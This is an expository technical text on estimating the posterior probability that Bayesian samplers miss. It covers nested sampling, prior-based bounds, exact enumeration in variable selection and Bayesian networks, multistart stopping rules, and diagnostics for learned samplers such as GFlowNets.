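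Nested sampling can also lose modes before it stops. Most programs generate a new point by copying a random live point and moving it with a Markov chain. Martiniani and colleagues explain that once the likelihood threshold rules out the path between two modes, a mode without live points stays empty for the rest of the run. This can happen when a liquid freezes. Almost all of the prior mass belongs to the liquid, so the crystal's region may have no live points when the threshold closes it off, although the crystal dominates later. They search for the best arrangements separately, by optimisation, and let the live points jump to them.

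Buchner (2026), in *Mode Collapse in Nested Sampling*, calculates how often such losses happen with two modes. If one mode has a fraction p of the prior mass above the current threshold, the chance that none of K independent live points starts there is (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 this is 37% with 100 live points and 1.8% with 400. A mode with live points can still lose them all by chance. Each step removes one point and copies another, so the number in the mode changes at random. Geneticists use the same mathematics for a gene variant that disappears from a small population.

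Buchner's rule of thumb is that the number of live points, K, should be well above H/p, where H is the information gained from the data in nats and p is the smaller mode's fraction. For p = 0.1 and H between 10 and 1,000, H/p is 100 to 10,000, or about 10 to 500 if the modes are separate for only a twentieth of the run. He concludes that accidental die-out is very rare with the usual settings. But the rule requires knowing p, which is unknown for an undiscovered mode.

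Nested sampling has had mixed results in published tests. *Importance Nested Sampling and the MultiNest Algorithm* reports a test on an egg-box surface, which has many equal peaks over two parameters, where the estimate of ln Z differed from the true value, 235.856, by about 0.02. In *Improving Gradient-guided Nested Sampling for Posterior Inference*, a version with a safeguard against losing modes found an average of 4.1 modes over ten runs with one number of live points and 9 with another. In the 2015 experiments of Grosse and colleagues, the nested sampling estimate was too low on average but much too high in many runs, so it is not a reliable bound in either direction.

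### A ceiling from the prior

All the methods so far evaluate weights at a limited number of points. Xu proves that no such method can certify that nothing is missing. Suppose an algorithm evaluates the weight and its first two derivatives, to finite precision, at N points of its choice. A bump can be added far from all N points that contains nearly all of the total weight but changes none of the computed values, so the algorithm returns the same answer with or without it. An upper bound on the missing weight therefore requires some information about the regions that were not evaluated.

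The prior can supply one. A theory's weight is its prior times its likelihood, so

unseen weight ≤ unseen prior mass × largest possible likelihood

Suppose the visited theories have 99.9% of the prior, no theory can have a likelihood above 0.00001, and the found weight is 0.0000001. The unseen weight is at most 0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.00000001. The total evidence Z is then at most 0.00000011, and the missing mass is at most 1/11, or about 9%. This bound holds even if the sampler got stuck, because the calculation takes only the list of visited theories from the sampler.

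The unseen prior mass and the maximum likelihood can often be calculated or bounded. The unseen prior mass is one minus the sum of the visited theories' priors. If that sum is hard to compute, the analyst can sample from the prior instead, which is usually easy. If 3,000 independent prior draws all fall inside the regions whose weight is already included in V, the unseen prior mass is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The likelihood has a maximum if the model includes noise. For example, if a measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum likelihood density is 3.99, reached by a theory that predicts the reading exactly.

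The bound is often weak. In the pipeline example, the unseen prior mass is 0.4. If we know only that a likelihood cannot exceed 1, the missing posterior mass is at most 0.4/(0.084 + 0.4), or 83%. If we know that it cannot exceed 0.30, the bound is 59%, still far above the true 16%. In the variable-selection problem with 2^100 equally likely subsets, any feasible run leaves almost all of the prior unseen, so the bound is close to 100%. The bound is tight only when the unseen prior mass is small compared with the prior of some visited theory that fits the data almost as well as any theory could.

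Dividing the unseen theories into groups, each with its own ceiling on the likelihood, gives a better bound. Suppose that the pressure readings limit the likelihood to 0.05 for sections 7 and 8, which together have a prior mass of 0.25, and to 0.15 for sections 9 and 10, which together have a prior mass of 0.15. The unseen weight is then at most 0.0125 + 0.0225 = 0.035, and the missing mass is at most 29%.

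Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, automate a version of this for models written as computer programs. Their tool divides the possible outcomes of each random choice into intervals and calculates the lowest and highest weight that a program run within those intervals could have. Adding these up over the whole prior gives lower and upper bounds on Z and on posterior probabilities, with no sampling error.

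In one example, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 km from home, takes random steps of up to 1 km in either direction, and arrives home with a step counter showing about 1.1 km. Two standard samplers gave clearly different answers for the starting point. The guaranteed bounds were tight enough to show that one answer was wrong and the other was plausible.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of random choices. With ten intervals for each of 20 choices, there are 10^20 combinations. Beutner and colleagues say that their tool works poorly in high dimensions and suggest using it mainly to test other inference software. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) develops new bounds for programs whose variables take whole-number values and whose loops may run indefinitely. One use it describes is bounding the probability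 that a program reaches an unsafe state.

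## Problems small enough to check exactly

On a small discrete problem, an analyst can calculate the evidence, Z, without sampling error. This gives the true missing mass of any run, so such problems are the best test of the methods described so far. Sometimes the analyst can list every theory and add up the weights. In other problems there are too many theories to list, but each weight is a product of simple factors, so dynamic programming, which stores and reuses partial sums, can still compute the exact total.

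### Thirty-four billion regressions

In 1997 George and McCulloch considered it feasible to list every subset when there were at most about 25 candidate variables. They ordered the subsets so that each differs from the last by one variable, and each weight then needs only a small update. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito extended this to about 35 variables in *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces*.

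Their dataset, Ozone35, has 178 measurements of ozone in the air at Upland, California. The candidate variables are seven weather readings, their squares and their pairwise products, 35 in all, which gives 2^35 or about 34 billion models. Every model has the same prior probability. The weight of a model with k variables, relative to the model with none, is

(1 + g)^((N − k − 1)/2) / (1 + g × r)^((N − 1)/2)

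where N is the number of observations, r is the share of the variation in ozone that the model leaves unexplained, and g is a constant, set here to N. An extra variable that explains nothing divides the weight by √179, or about 13.

Adding up all the weights took 150 processors about 20 hours and gave a total of 1.13 × 10^50. The most probable model had a posterior probability of only 0.09%, and the 1,000 most probable models together had 7%.

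The researchers then ran three samplers ten times each, for 10,000 steps per run. One was a Markov chain, which estimated probabilities from how often it visited each model. The others were Bayesian adaptive sampling (BAS), designed by Clyde, Ghosh and Littman, and a stochastic search by Berger and Molina. Both search for good models, guided by running estimates of how likely each variable is to belong in the model. They then set the probability of every unvisited model to zero and rescale the rest.

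The 1,000 most probable models found in a run held about 5% of the posterior for the Markov chain, 4% for BAS and 3% for the stochastic search. Each run found at most 10,000 models, and the others cannot be more probable on average than the top 1,000, so a whole run held at most ten times these percentages. A typical run of any of the three methods therefore missed at least about half of the posterior.

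Despite this, one method gave accurate answers. The table shows the probability that the true model includes a given variable, called its inclusion probability, from the first run of each method:

| Variable | Exact | Visit frequencies | BAS | Stochastic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature × visibility | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.965 | 0.879 |
| Humidity × temperature | 0.636 | 0.634 | 0.493 | 1.000 |
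| Humidity × inversion height | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.929 | 0.077 |
| Temperature × inversion height | 0.349 | 0.346 | 0.091 | 0.975 |
| Wind speed × pressure gradient | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Average error over all 35 | | 0.003 | 0.145 | 0.175 |

BAS overestimated the probabilities of six of the 35 variables and underestimated the rest. Five of those six were in the model it ranked highest. The rescaled estimates were therefore biased towards the best model and models similar to it.

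The Markov chain also visited the best model in all ten runs, while BAS found it in nine and the stochastic search in five. The chain's result is what the model's posterior probability of 0.0009 would suggest, since 10,000 independent draws would miss such a model only about once in 8,000 runs.

### Why the frequencies were accurate

García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito attribute the result to unbiasedness. If a sampler draws models in proportion to their posterior probability, the share of draws that include a variable equals, on average, that variable's inclusion probability. With n independent draws, the typical error for a probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 0.005 for 10,000 draws. This error doesn't depend on the number of possible models, so it doesn't matter that the chain visited fewer than one in three million of them.

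Rescaling can be far less accurate than sampling frequencies from the same draws. Suppose model A has a posterior probability of 0.2 and excludes variable X, while the other 0.8 is spread evenly over a million models that include X. In 1,000 independent draws, about 200 are model A and about 800 are different models from the million. The frequency estimate for X is about 0.8, which is correct. Rescaling uses only the weights of the models found. These 800 models have a combined posterior probability of 0.00064, so the rescaled estimate for X is 0.00064/0.20064, or about 0.003.

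The ozone experiment does not isolate the difference between frequencies and rescaling, because the methods also searched differently. The unbiasedness argument assumes that the chain's draws follow the posterior. Dependence between draws added some error. For humidity × temperature, the formula gave a typical error of 0.005, but the estimates varied by 0.012 across the ten runs.

### Sixty-five variables

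The researchers repeated the experiment with all ten original readings, their squares and their products. This dataset, Ozone65, has 65 variables, which give about 3.7 × 10^19 possible models. The same enumeration would take more than 350 years on a million processors.

Each method again ran ten times, now for 100,000 steps per run. In nine of the ten runs, visit frequencies gave the same set of variables with inclusion probabilities above one half. The tenth run added one variable, which had an estimated probability of 0.497 in the first run, with a typical error of 0.002. BAS gave eight different sets in ten runs, and the stochastic search gave ten. The researchers see the same bias as before, but without an exact answer this is only evidence of consistency.

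All three methods found about the same total weight in their best 1,000 models, but converting that weight into a share of the posterior requires Z. The repeated runs allow a rough guess. The Markov chain visited the best known model in three runs out of ten, so if its draws were independent, that model's posterior probability would be about 3.6 × 10^−6. The best 1,000 models in a run had about 80 times as much weight, or 0.03% of the posterior, so all 100,000 visited models had at most about 3%. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two because they rest on only three successful runs, but they suggest that the run missed well over 90% of the posterior.

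### When rescaling wins

Clyde, Ghosh and Littman favoured rescaling because a chain in a huge model space rarely visits the same model twice, so visit frequencies are a poor guide to any one model's probability. *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (Taylor-Rodriguez, Womack and Bliznyuk, 2015) reports an exact test that also supported rescaling. Under a heredity condition, a model can include a square or a product only if it also includes the variables that make it up. With five variables, this leaves 38,619 models, few enough to list.

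They measured the error by total variation distance, the largest error that an estimate makes in the probability of any set of models. The table shows the averages:

| Observations | Steps | Rescaling | Visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5,000 | 0.0079 | 0.2625 |
| 30 | 50,000 | 0.0062 | 0.2540 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.0010 | 0.2165 |
| 200 | 50,000 | 0.0007 | 0.2149 |

The total variation distance of a rescaled estimate is exactly the missing mass. Rescaling raises the probability of every model found, so the only underestimates are for the missing models, and they add up to the missing mass. The search therefore left between 0.07% and 0.8% of the posterior unexplored. Visit frequencies also assign zero to unvisited models, so their distance is at least the missing mass, and rescaling always does at least as well by this measure on the same set of models.

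The set of models available was also larger here. Before each local move, the algorithm calculates the weight of every allowed model that differs from the current one by a single term. All of these weights count towards V, even if the chain never moves to those models.

The errors in the frequency column are harder to explain. They barely changed with ten times as many steps, which should shrink random error by a factor of about three. Taylor-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to slow convergence, but it could also be that the chain does not quite sample from the posterior. In that case, we could learn little from the table about visit frequencies in general.

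The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure error differently. Total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of models, including sets with only one model. An inclusion probability is a sum over thousands of models, so random errors in their individual frequencies mostly cancel out. In the example with model A, both estimates have a total variation distance of about 0.8, but the frequency estimate for X is right.

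For a broad question, the better method depends on how much mass is missing. Rescaling can be wrong by up to the missing mass, while the frequency from 10,000 independent draws has a typical error of at most 0.5 percentage points. Rescaling is therefore safer when the missing mass is well below 0.5%, as in most of the heredity tests, but a poor choice when half the posterior is missing, as in Ozone35.

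The missing mass depends on how much the prior concentrates the posterior, as well as on the number of models. Taylor-Rodriguez and colleagues also analysed Los Angeles ozone data with 44 terms and about 70 billion models that satisfy the stricter of their heredity conditions. With equal priors, the 500 most probable models held 42% of the posterior probability. With priors that penalise complicated models, they held at least 99%. Nobody listed all 70 billion models, so the true shares may be smaller.

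The Horvitz–Thompson correction that Clyde and Ghosh use can correct the rescaled estimate when the sampler has missed much of the posterior probability. In the example with model A, each small model had a 0.08% chance of being seen in 1,000 draws. Dividing its posterior probability of 0.0000008 by that chance gives 0.001, and 800 of these add up to 0.8. Adding model A's 0.2 brings the total to 1, so the estimate for X is again 80%. Clyde and Ghosh describe their estimator as approximately unbiased and say it needs little extra computation.

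### Adding up networks without listing them

Bayesian networks provide exact totals for much larger sets of theories. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows between variables show direct dependence and never form a loop. Each possible diagram is a theory, and there are about 10^4 diagrams for five variables and 10^18 for ten.

A network's weight is a product of one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable and its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it). Dynamic programming uses this to sum weights over orderings of the variables in which parents come before their children. Every network has at least one such ordering. For each variable that could come last in a set, the calculation sums that variable's factor over its possible sets of parents and multiplies the result by the total for the remaining variables. Adding these products gives the total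 for the set. The calculation starts with the empty set and stores one total for each subset.

This sum counts a network once for every ordering that fits it. With two variables, the network with no arrow fits both orderings, so the sum counts it twice. A slower algorithm by Tian and He gives the correct total.

*Bayesian Model Averaging Using the k-best Bayesian Network Structures* (Tian, He and Ram, 2012) uses a similar recursion to find the k most probable networks and compares their combined weight with the exact total. For a dataset of nursery-school applications, with nine variables and 12,960 records, the 100 best networks had essentially all of the probability. For a tic-tac-toe dataset, with ten variables and 958 records, the best 1,000 had 76%. For a dataset of zoo animals, with 17 variables and only 101 records, the best 100 had about one part in 100 million.

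They also tested a common rule for when to stop searching, which ignores models at least 20 times less probable than the best one. On synthetic data with 15 variables and 5,000 records, the 100th best network was about 2,400 times less probable than the best, yet the 100 best together had only 0.0003% of the posterior. A steep fall in probability among the models found is therefore no evidence that little probability is left, because the number of worse models can grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The 100 networks still identified the true arrows almost as well as the full posterior did, so the missing probability mattered little for that question.

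### Independent draws

He, Tian and Wu (2015), in *Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks of Moderate Size by Efficient Sampling*, used the stored totals to draw networks with no Markov chain:

1. Draw the last variable in the ordering, with probability proportional to the total weight of the orderings that end with it.
2. Do the same for each earlier position, using the variables that remain.
3. Draw each variable's parents from the variables ahead of it, in proportion to the weights.

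The draws are independent, so mixing time is not a concern, but they over-represent networks that fit many orderings. He and colleagues therefore discard duplicates, recalculate each network's weight without this distortion, and rescale the weights.

The experiments used the method on 33 combinations of dataset and sample size, with 30,000 draws and 20 runs each. The table compares the average share of the posterior that the draws covered with the share held by the k best networks. Memory limited k for the larger problems.

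| Dataset | Variables | Records | 30,000 draws | k best (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 10 | 958 | 99.4% | 69.4% (100) |
| Housing | 14 | 506 | 11.0% | 2.9% (100) |
| Vehicle | 19 | 846 | 94.3% | 53.9% (40) |
| Child | 20 | 100 | 0.3% | 0.1% (20) |
| Child | 20 | 5,000 | 99.4% | 82.1% (20) |
| German | 21 | 1,000 | 74.2% | 7.8% (9) |

The amount of data affected coverage more than the number of variables did. On the Child dataset, the same number of draws covered almost none of the posterior probability with 100 records and almost all of it with 5,000, because more data concentrates the posterior on fewer networks.

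Coverage was again worst on the zoo data, where the 30,000 draws covered about two parts in 100 billion of the posterior probability, less than a thousandth of what the best 100 networks covered. Even so, the sampled networks gave better estimates of which arrows exist, with a total error of 19.7, compared with 35.1 for the best 100. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the best networks all resemble one another, while the sampled ones include a wider range of local structures.

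The same tests show that visit frequencies can be inaccurate when a chain does not sample well. In 32 of the 33 cases, the rescaled draws had a smaller average error than a Markov chain run for 190,000 steps. On the tic-tac-toe data, the chain's errors over the 90 possible arrows totaled 15.0, compared with 0.02 for the rescaled draws. Visit frequencies are unbiased only if the chain's draws follow the posterior. Without the exact total, these errors would have been hard to detect.

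### A guaranteed interval

Once Z is known exactly, the missing mass gives limits on the probability of any feature, such as an arrow between two variables. Let D be the share of the posterior that the found networks hold, and let q be the rescaled estimate of the feature's probability. The found networks contribute exactly D × q. The missing networks contribute nothing if none of them has the feature and 1 − D if all of them do. The true probability therefore lies between

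D × q and D × q + (1 − D)

Tian and colleagues proved this for the k best networks, and it holds for any set of networks, however an analyst found them. Unlike a confidence interval, it cannot be wrong if the model assumptions and the arithmetic are correct.

For the German credit data, He and colleagues increased the number of draws to 600,000. The run took about 25 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, and the networks it found covered 91.74% of the posterior on average, leaving 8.26% unexplored. At that coverage, an arrow with a rescaled estimate of 0.95 has a true probability of at least 0.9174 × 0.95 = 0.8715 and at most 0.8715 + 0.0826 = 0.9541. If none of the found networks has the arrow, its probability is between 0 and 0.0826.

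The interval's width is always 1 − D, which is 0.083 here. With the nine best networks, the most that memory allowed, the interval was 0.922 wide and gave almost no information. On the Housing data, 30,000 draws leave an interval 0.89 wide, and on the zoo data the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

These limits also apply to features whose probability the exact algorithms cannot compute directly. Dynamic programming gives the exact probability of a single arrow, but not, in general, of a combination such as "X influences Y through some chain of arrows, but does not influence Z". Computing the limits only requires checking whether each network found has the feature.

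With about 18,400 independent draws, the frequency of any one feature is within 0.01 of its true probability with 95% confidence, however much posterior mass the draws have missed. But this holds only for the distorted posterior, which favours networks with many orderings. On the German data, that distortion alone shifted the arrow probabilities by a total of 3.7.

### Where exact sums stop

For regression, the computing time needed to list every model doubles with each extra variable. The Ozone35 calculation, with 35 variables, took about 3,000 processor-hours, so one with 45 would take about three million. Faster computers therefore make it feasible to include only a few more variables.

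For Bayesian networks, He and colleagues put the limit at about 25 variables in 2015, mainly because of memory. The number of stored values grows in proportion to n × 2^n for n variables, which at eight bytes each takes about 7 gigabytes for 25 variables and 10 terabytes for 35. The algorithm for the correct total also takes time that grows as 3^n, so adding ten variables multiplies that part of the work by about 59,000.

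Samplers can handle much larger networks than exact summation can. *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (Kuipers, Suter and Moffa, 2018) does this by combining a Markov chain with statistical tests that rule out arrows. Without the exact total, though, there is no guaranteed interval, and an upper bound on Z has to come from one of the weaker methods for problems without an exact sum. If the tests also wrongly exclude an arrow and the chain cannot restore it, every network with that arrow adds to the missing mass.

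## Restarts and learned samplers

A sampler can produce independent draws from some distribution q other than the posterior. The counting methods still work on such draws, but they estimate the missing mass under q, which is the chance that the next draw from the same procedure will be new. The posterior probability of the unvisited theories may be very different.

Suppose a posterior spreads 60% of its probability evenly over 50 theories in one mode and puts the other 40% on a single theory in a distant mode. The sampler draws the distant theory only 0.1% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the 50. A run of 1,000 draws misses the distant theory with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%. In such a run, each of the 50 theories appears about 20 times, so there are no singletons and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. That is close to the missing mass under the sampler's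 distribution q, which is 0.1%, but the missing mass under the posterior is 40%.

The total variation distance between q and the posterior is the most their probabilities can differ for any set of theories, including the unvisited ones. In the example, the gap for the unvisited theories equals this distance, 39.9 percentage points. Adding the distance to an upper bound on the unvisited probability under q gives an upper bound under the posterior, but the analyst rarely knows the distance because it depends on the theories that q neglects.

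A limit on the ratio between the two distributions would also help. If the posterior never gives a theory more than C times the probability that q gives it, the missing mass under the posterior is at most C times the missing mass under q. Here C is 400, so to show that less than 1% of the posterior is missing, the analyst must show that less than 0.0025% of q is missing. By the rule of three, that takes about 120,000 new draws from q, none of which produces a theory not seen before.

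As before, a single draw of the distant theory is enough for the known weights to correct the error, so only modes the sampler never draws are dangerous.

### Counting optima from random starting points

To find the highest peak of a function, an analyst can climb from a random starting point until no nearby point is higher, then repeat from many other random points. If the function is the weight, the peaks are modes. Each peak has a region of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Because the starts are independent, the climbs are independent draws of peaks, and the probability of drawing a peak is the probability that a random start falls in its region.

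Zieliński (1981), in *A statistical estimate of the structure of multi-extremal problems*, analysed such searches statistically, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, extended the results. Their prior treats every number of optima as equally probable and, for a given number, every division of the starting points among them as equally probable. If n searches have found w different optima, then:

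- the expected share of starting points that lead to unseen optima = w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1))
- the expected number of optima = w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)
- the probability that the searches have found every optimum = the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w

For example, if 100 searches find five optima, the unseen share is 0.3%, the expected number of optima is 5.3, and there is a 74% chance that all of them have been found. The formulas depend only on the number of searches n and the number of optima found w, so they give the same results whether the searches found each optimum 20 times or found one of them 96 times and the others once each. Good–Turing would give 0% in the first case and 4% in the second.

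These formulas lead to several rules for when to stop searching. One is to stop when the expected number of optima rounds to the number found, which takes 68 searches if five have been found and 233 if ten have. Another is to stop when the unseen share falls below a chosen threshold, which takes 174 searches if five optima have been found and the threshold is 0.1%.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan prefer rules that also weigh the effort of searching. If missing an optimum is as bad as running 100 more searches, it is worth continuing while the chance that the next search finds a new one is above 1/100. If five optima have been found, this rule stops after 56 searches.

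They tested four such rules on seven standard functions with between two and ten optima. The rules mostly worked, but on the function with ten optima, only the strictest, which applies a fixed penalty if any optimum is missing, ran long enough to find them all. It ran for twice as long as necessary.

The estimated unseen share depends heavily on the prior when all the searches agree. Economists often restart a solver to check that a model of a market has only one equilibrium, and *Inference From Random Restarts* (Nehzati and Cussen, 2026) gives this practice a statistical basis. Suppose 100 restarts all reach the same solution. The formula above gives an unseen share of 0.02%, but a uniform prior on the size of that solution's region of attraction gives an expected unseen share of 1/102, or about 1%, which is 50 times as large.

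Whether the solution is unique is even harder to determine. In one of Nehzati and Cussen's models, 100 identical results raise a 50% prior probability of uniqueness to 99%, but raise a 1% prior to only 50%. Another model allows several solutions with very unequal regions of attraction. With a 50% prior, the guaranteed minimum probability of uniqueness is 55% after ten identical results and only 68% after 10,000.

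They also describe a case where restarts gave false reassurance. In 1994 Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire reported that their solver always reached the same equilibrium from different starting points. In 2010 David Besanko and colleagues found up to nine equilibria in a closely related model and proved that the 1994 algorithm can systematically fail to reach certain kinds of equilibrium. If no starting point leads to a solution, more restarts of the same solver cannot find it.

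All these formulas concern the chance that a starting point leads to an unseen optimum, which is different from that optimum's posterior weight. For example, the starting points might be uniform over a 1,000-kilometre range, with a single narrow peak attracting only the 0.1% that fall within one particular kilometre. If the average posterior density over that kilometre is 670 times that elsewhere, the peak holds 40% of the posterior. A thousand searches have a 37% chance of missing it. If they all end at one other peak, the formula gives an unseen share of 0.0002%, 200,000 times smaller than the posterior probability they missed.

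The region of attraction also depends on the solver and on how the analyst chooses the starting points. Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that the starts need not be uniform. If they aren't, each region's share is its probability under the chosen distribution. If the analyst drew the starts from the prior, the unseen share would measure prior probability, but it would still not account for how well the unseen theories fit the data.

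### How a learned sampler trains

Some recent methods train a neural network to draw theories in proportion to their weights instead of searching for modes. The trained network makes each draw from scratch, so the draws are independent, and q is the distribution the network has learned.

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds a theory in steps. For variable selection, it could start with no variables, add one at a time, and decide when to stop. It learns the probability of each step and an estimate Ẑ of the evidence. It also uses backward probabilities, which describe taking a finished theory apart step by step. The subset {A, B} has two routes, A first or B first, so each might have a backward probability of 1/2. A common training goal, trajectory balance, is that every route to a theory of weight w satisfies

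Ẑ × (probability of building the theory by this route) = w × (backward probability of the route)

The backward probabilities of all the routes to a theory sum to 1, so summing the equation over those routes gives Ẑ × q = w, where q is the probability that the network draws the theory. If the equation holds for every route, the network samples theories exactly in proportion to their weight. Training reduces the loss, the average squared logarithm of the ratio between the equation's two sides.

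Training averages the loss only over the routes it visits. Take the earlier posterior with two equal modes of 50 theories, each of weight 1, and suppose that each theory has a single route. A network has learned Ẑ = 50, draws each theory in the first mode with probability 1/50, and gives the whole second mode a probability of one in a billion. On every route to the first mode, both sides of the equation equal 1, so the loss is zero. On a route to the second mode the squared logarithm is 429, but if the network trains on its own draws, such a route comes up only about once in a billion draws. The average loss is therefore about 0.0000004, although the network almost never samples half of the posterior.

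Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a bound that makes this dependence explicit. The Jeffreys divergence between the network's distribution and the target is at most

c × √(2 × R × L)

where L is half the average squared logarithm and c measures the total disagreement between the building and backward probabilities, which is at most 2 for trajectory balance. R is the coverage factor. It compares each route's share of the disagreement with its share of the training draws and takes the largest ratio. In the example L is about 0.0000002, but R is 500 million, so the bound is about 15 nats and the true divergence is about 10. If training never visits a route on which the two sides disagree, R is infinite and the bound gives no information.

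If the training routes covered all 100 theories evenly, the average squared logarithm would be about 215 and training would have a large error to correct. Many training schemes therefore add exploration, for instance by replacing some of the network's steps with random ones. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that, on a target made of rings, a network with random exploration may still draw too often from a region it has already learned well and misrepresent other regions of high probability.

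A diffusion sampler starts from random noise and moves it towards the target in many small steps, using a network to choose the direction. It can also leave regions of high probability unexplored. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) tests such a method on a 24 × 24 grid of magnetic spins at low temperature, where nearly all the probability is split equally, by symmetry, between states with almost all spins up and states with almost all spins down. The network soon learned to produce only one kind, and training on its own draws reinforced this, so the sampler missed about half of the probability.

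A network can sometimes give sensible probabilities to theories that were not in its training data. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that GFlowNets learn functions with structure that helps them generalise. They were surprised to find that the networks are also sensitive to training on draws from another source. Generalisation is least likely to help with a mode that looks nothing like the theories in the training draws, and counting repeats does not detect such a mode.

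*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a network that visits every theory in training can learn the wrong distribution. When the theories are graphs, many GFlowNets use a type of network that cannot tell certain graphs apart. In one test the network had to choose between two such graphs with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. It gave each a probability of 0.5, and the error of 0.4 remained throughout training. The error disappeared when the researchers let the network take into account the graph each step would produce.

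### Measures that overlook a missing mode

The usual checks on a trained sampler use only its own draws. Each draw has an importance weight, which is the theory's weight divided by the probability that the sampler gives it. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of draws n, is

(sum of the importance weights)² / (n × sum of their squares)

The effective sample size equals 1 when all the importance weights are the same, which is true of a perfect sampler but also of one that reproduces one mode exactly and ignores the rest. Xu tested a sampler of the second kind on a target with eight modes in 16 dimensions. Its effective sample size was between 0.98 and 1.00 across runs, although it missed 87% of the probability. When Xu trained networks normally, those that reached only two of the eight modes scored between 0.91 and 0.97 and missed 78–87% of the probability.

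*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) found the same pattern with normalizing flows, which are networks that reversibly transform simple random numbers so that the probability of each draw is easy to calculate. On a two-dimensional target, two of the paper's training methods captured only two wells and covered about half of an independent reference sample, although their effective sample size was above 0.97.

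In the example where the sampler gives a distant theory 0.1% probability instead of 40%, the effective sample size is exactly 100% in the 37% of 1,000-draw runs that miss the theory. If the theory appears even once, the effective sample size falls to about 0.6%. The measure is therefore very sensitive to modes the sampler draws too rarely, but it cannot detect modes the sampler never draws.

Xu proves that comparing the sampler's estimate of Z with an independent one has the opposite weakness. The average importance weight equals Z for any sampler that can reach every theory, however badly it divides its draws between modes. In Xu's tests on twelve constructed samplers, the comparison showed nothing missing when up to 64% of the probability was in the wrong modes. This matters less for estimating the missing mass, because an analyst can use the importance weights to correct the proportions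 of modes already found.

In their plain form, many diffusion samplers do not allow even these checks. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) explains that they do not provide the exact probability of a draw, which also makes their errors hard to correct afterwards. Analysts can instead calculate importance weights for the whole path from noise to the final draw, but the resulting bounds on Z are looser.

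Other popular scores are higher when a sampler finds good theories, whether or not it draws them at the right rate. Da Silva and colleagues examined one called accuracy, which is the average weight of the draws divided by the average weight a correct sampler would obtain, capped at 100%. A sampler that always returned the single best theory would score 100%.

The researchers then trained networks with two modified methods whose training goal did not tie the final step to the theory's true weight, so even a perfect loss would leave the distribution wrong. Both methods scored 100% on every task they were tried on. The standard method, which did learn the right distribution, scored 94% on sets, 81% on bags (sets that allow repeats) and 97% on DNA sequences. On sets and bags, the modified methods also found more modes and better top theories.

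### What a more reliable test requires

Detecting a missing mode is much easier with true samples from the target. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of twelve targets and compares the available measures. One is the evidence upper bound on ln Z, which needs true samples. When a true sample falls in a neglected mode, the sampler's probability there is very low, so the importance weight is very large and raises the bound. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn the sampler's draws into the true ones, and the maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many features of the two sets.

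Only five of the twelve targets have true samples. The other seven, which include statistical models of credit and cancer data, lack them, as real posteriors do. A good score on an artificial target is evidence about the training method, but it cannot show whether a particular run on real data has missed a mode.

Blessing and colleagues also propose entropic mode coverage, which requires a list of the modes but no true samples. It measures how evenly the draws are spread over the modes, from 0 if all the draws fall in one mode to 1 if every mode gets an equal share. A sampler that reaches two of four equal modes evenly scores 0.5. A separate version handles modes of unequal probability. The list is available for only four of the twelve targets. An analyst who had one for a real posterior could check each mode directly.

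Da Silva and colleagues designed a measure that needs neither true samples nor a list of modes. Flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS) works as follows:

1. Choose a small random group of theories.
2. Calculate the network's probability for each and rescale these to sum to 1 within the group.
3. Rescale the theories' weights in the same way.
4. Find the total variation distance between the two sets of numbers, and average it over many groups.

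The evidence Z cancels in the rescaling. On sets and sequences small enough to calculate the true total variation distance, the rank correlation between FCS and that distance was 0.99 and 0.90 respectively, and FCS was up to 1,000 times faster to compute.

If every group of the chosen size has some chance of selection, FCS is zero only for a correct sampler. In practice, the researchers form the groups from theories that a fixed sampling policy reaches. If that policy never reaches the neglected mode, every group can match perfectly. Their guarantee for a finite number of groups also includes a term for the largest error over any group, which the analyst does not know.

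The table shows several measures for the earlier network that gives one of two equal modes a probability of one in a billion. The values are for runs in which none of the network's own draws come from the neglected mode.

| Measure | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | The network's draws and their probabilities | 1 (the best score) |
| Evidence lower bound | The network's draws and their probabilities | 0.7 nats below ln Z |
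| Evidence upper bound | True samples | 9.7 nats above ln Z |
| Entropic mode coverage | A list of the modes | 0 (the worst score) |
| FCS, groups from the network's draws | The network's probabilities | 0 (the best score) |
| FCS, random groups of ten from all 100 theories | The network's probabilities and a way to reach all theories | 0.50 (equal to the true distance) |

Detecting the lower bound's shortfall requires already knowing Z, because the same value could be an exact result for a smaller Z.

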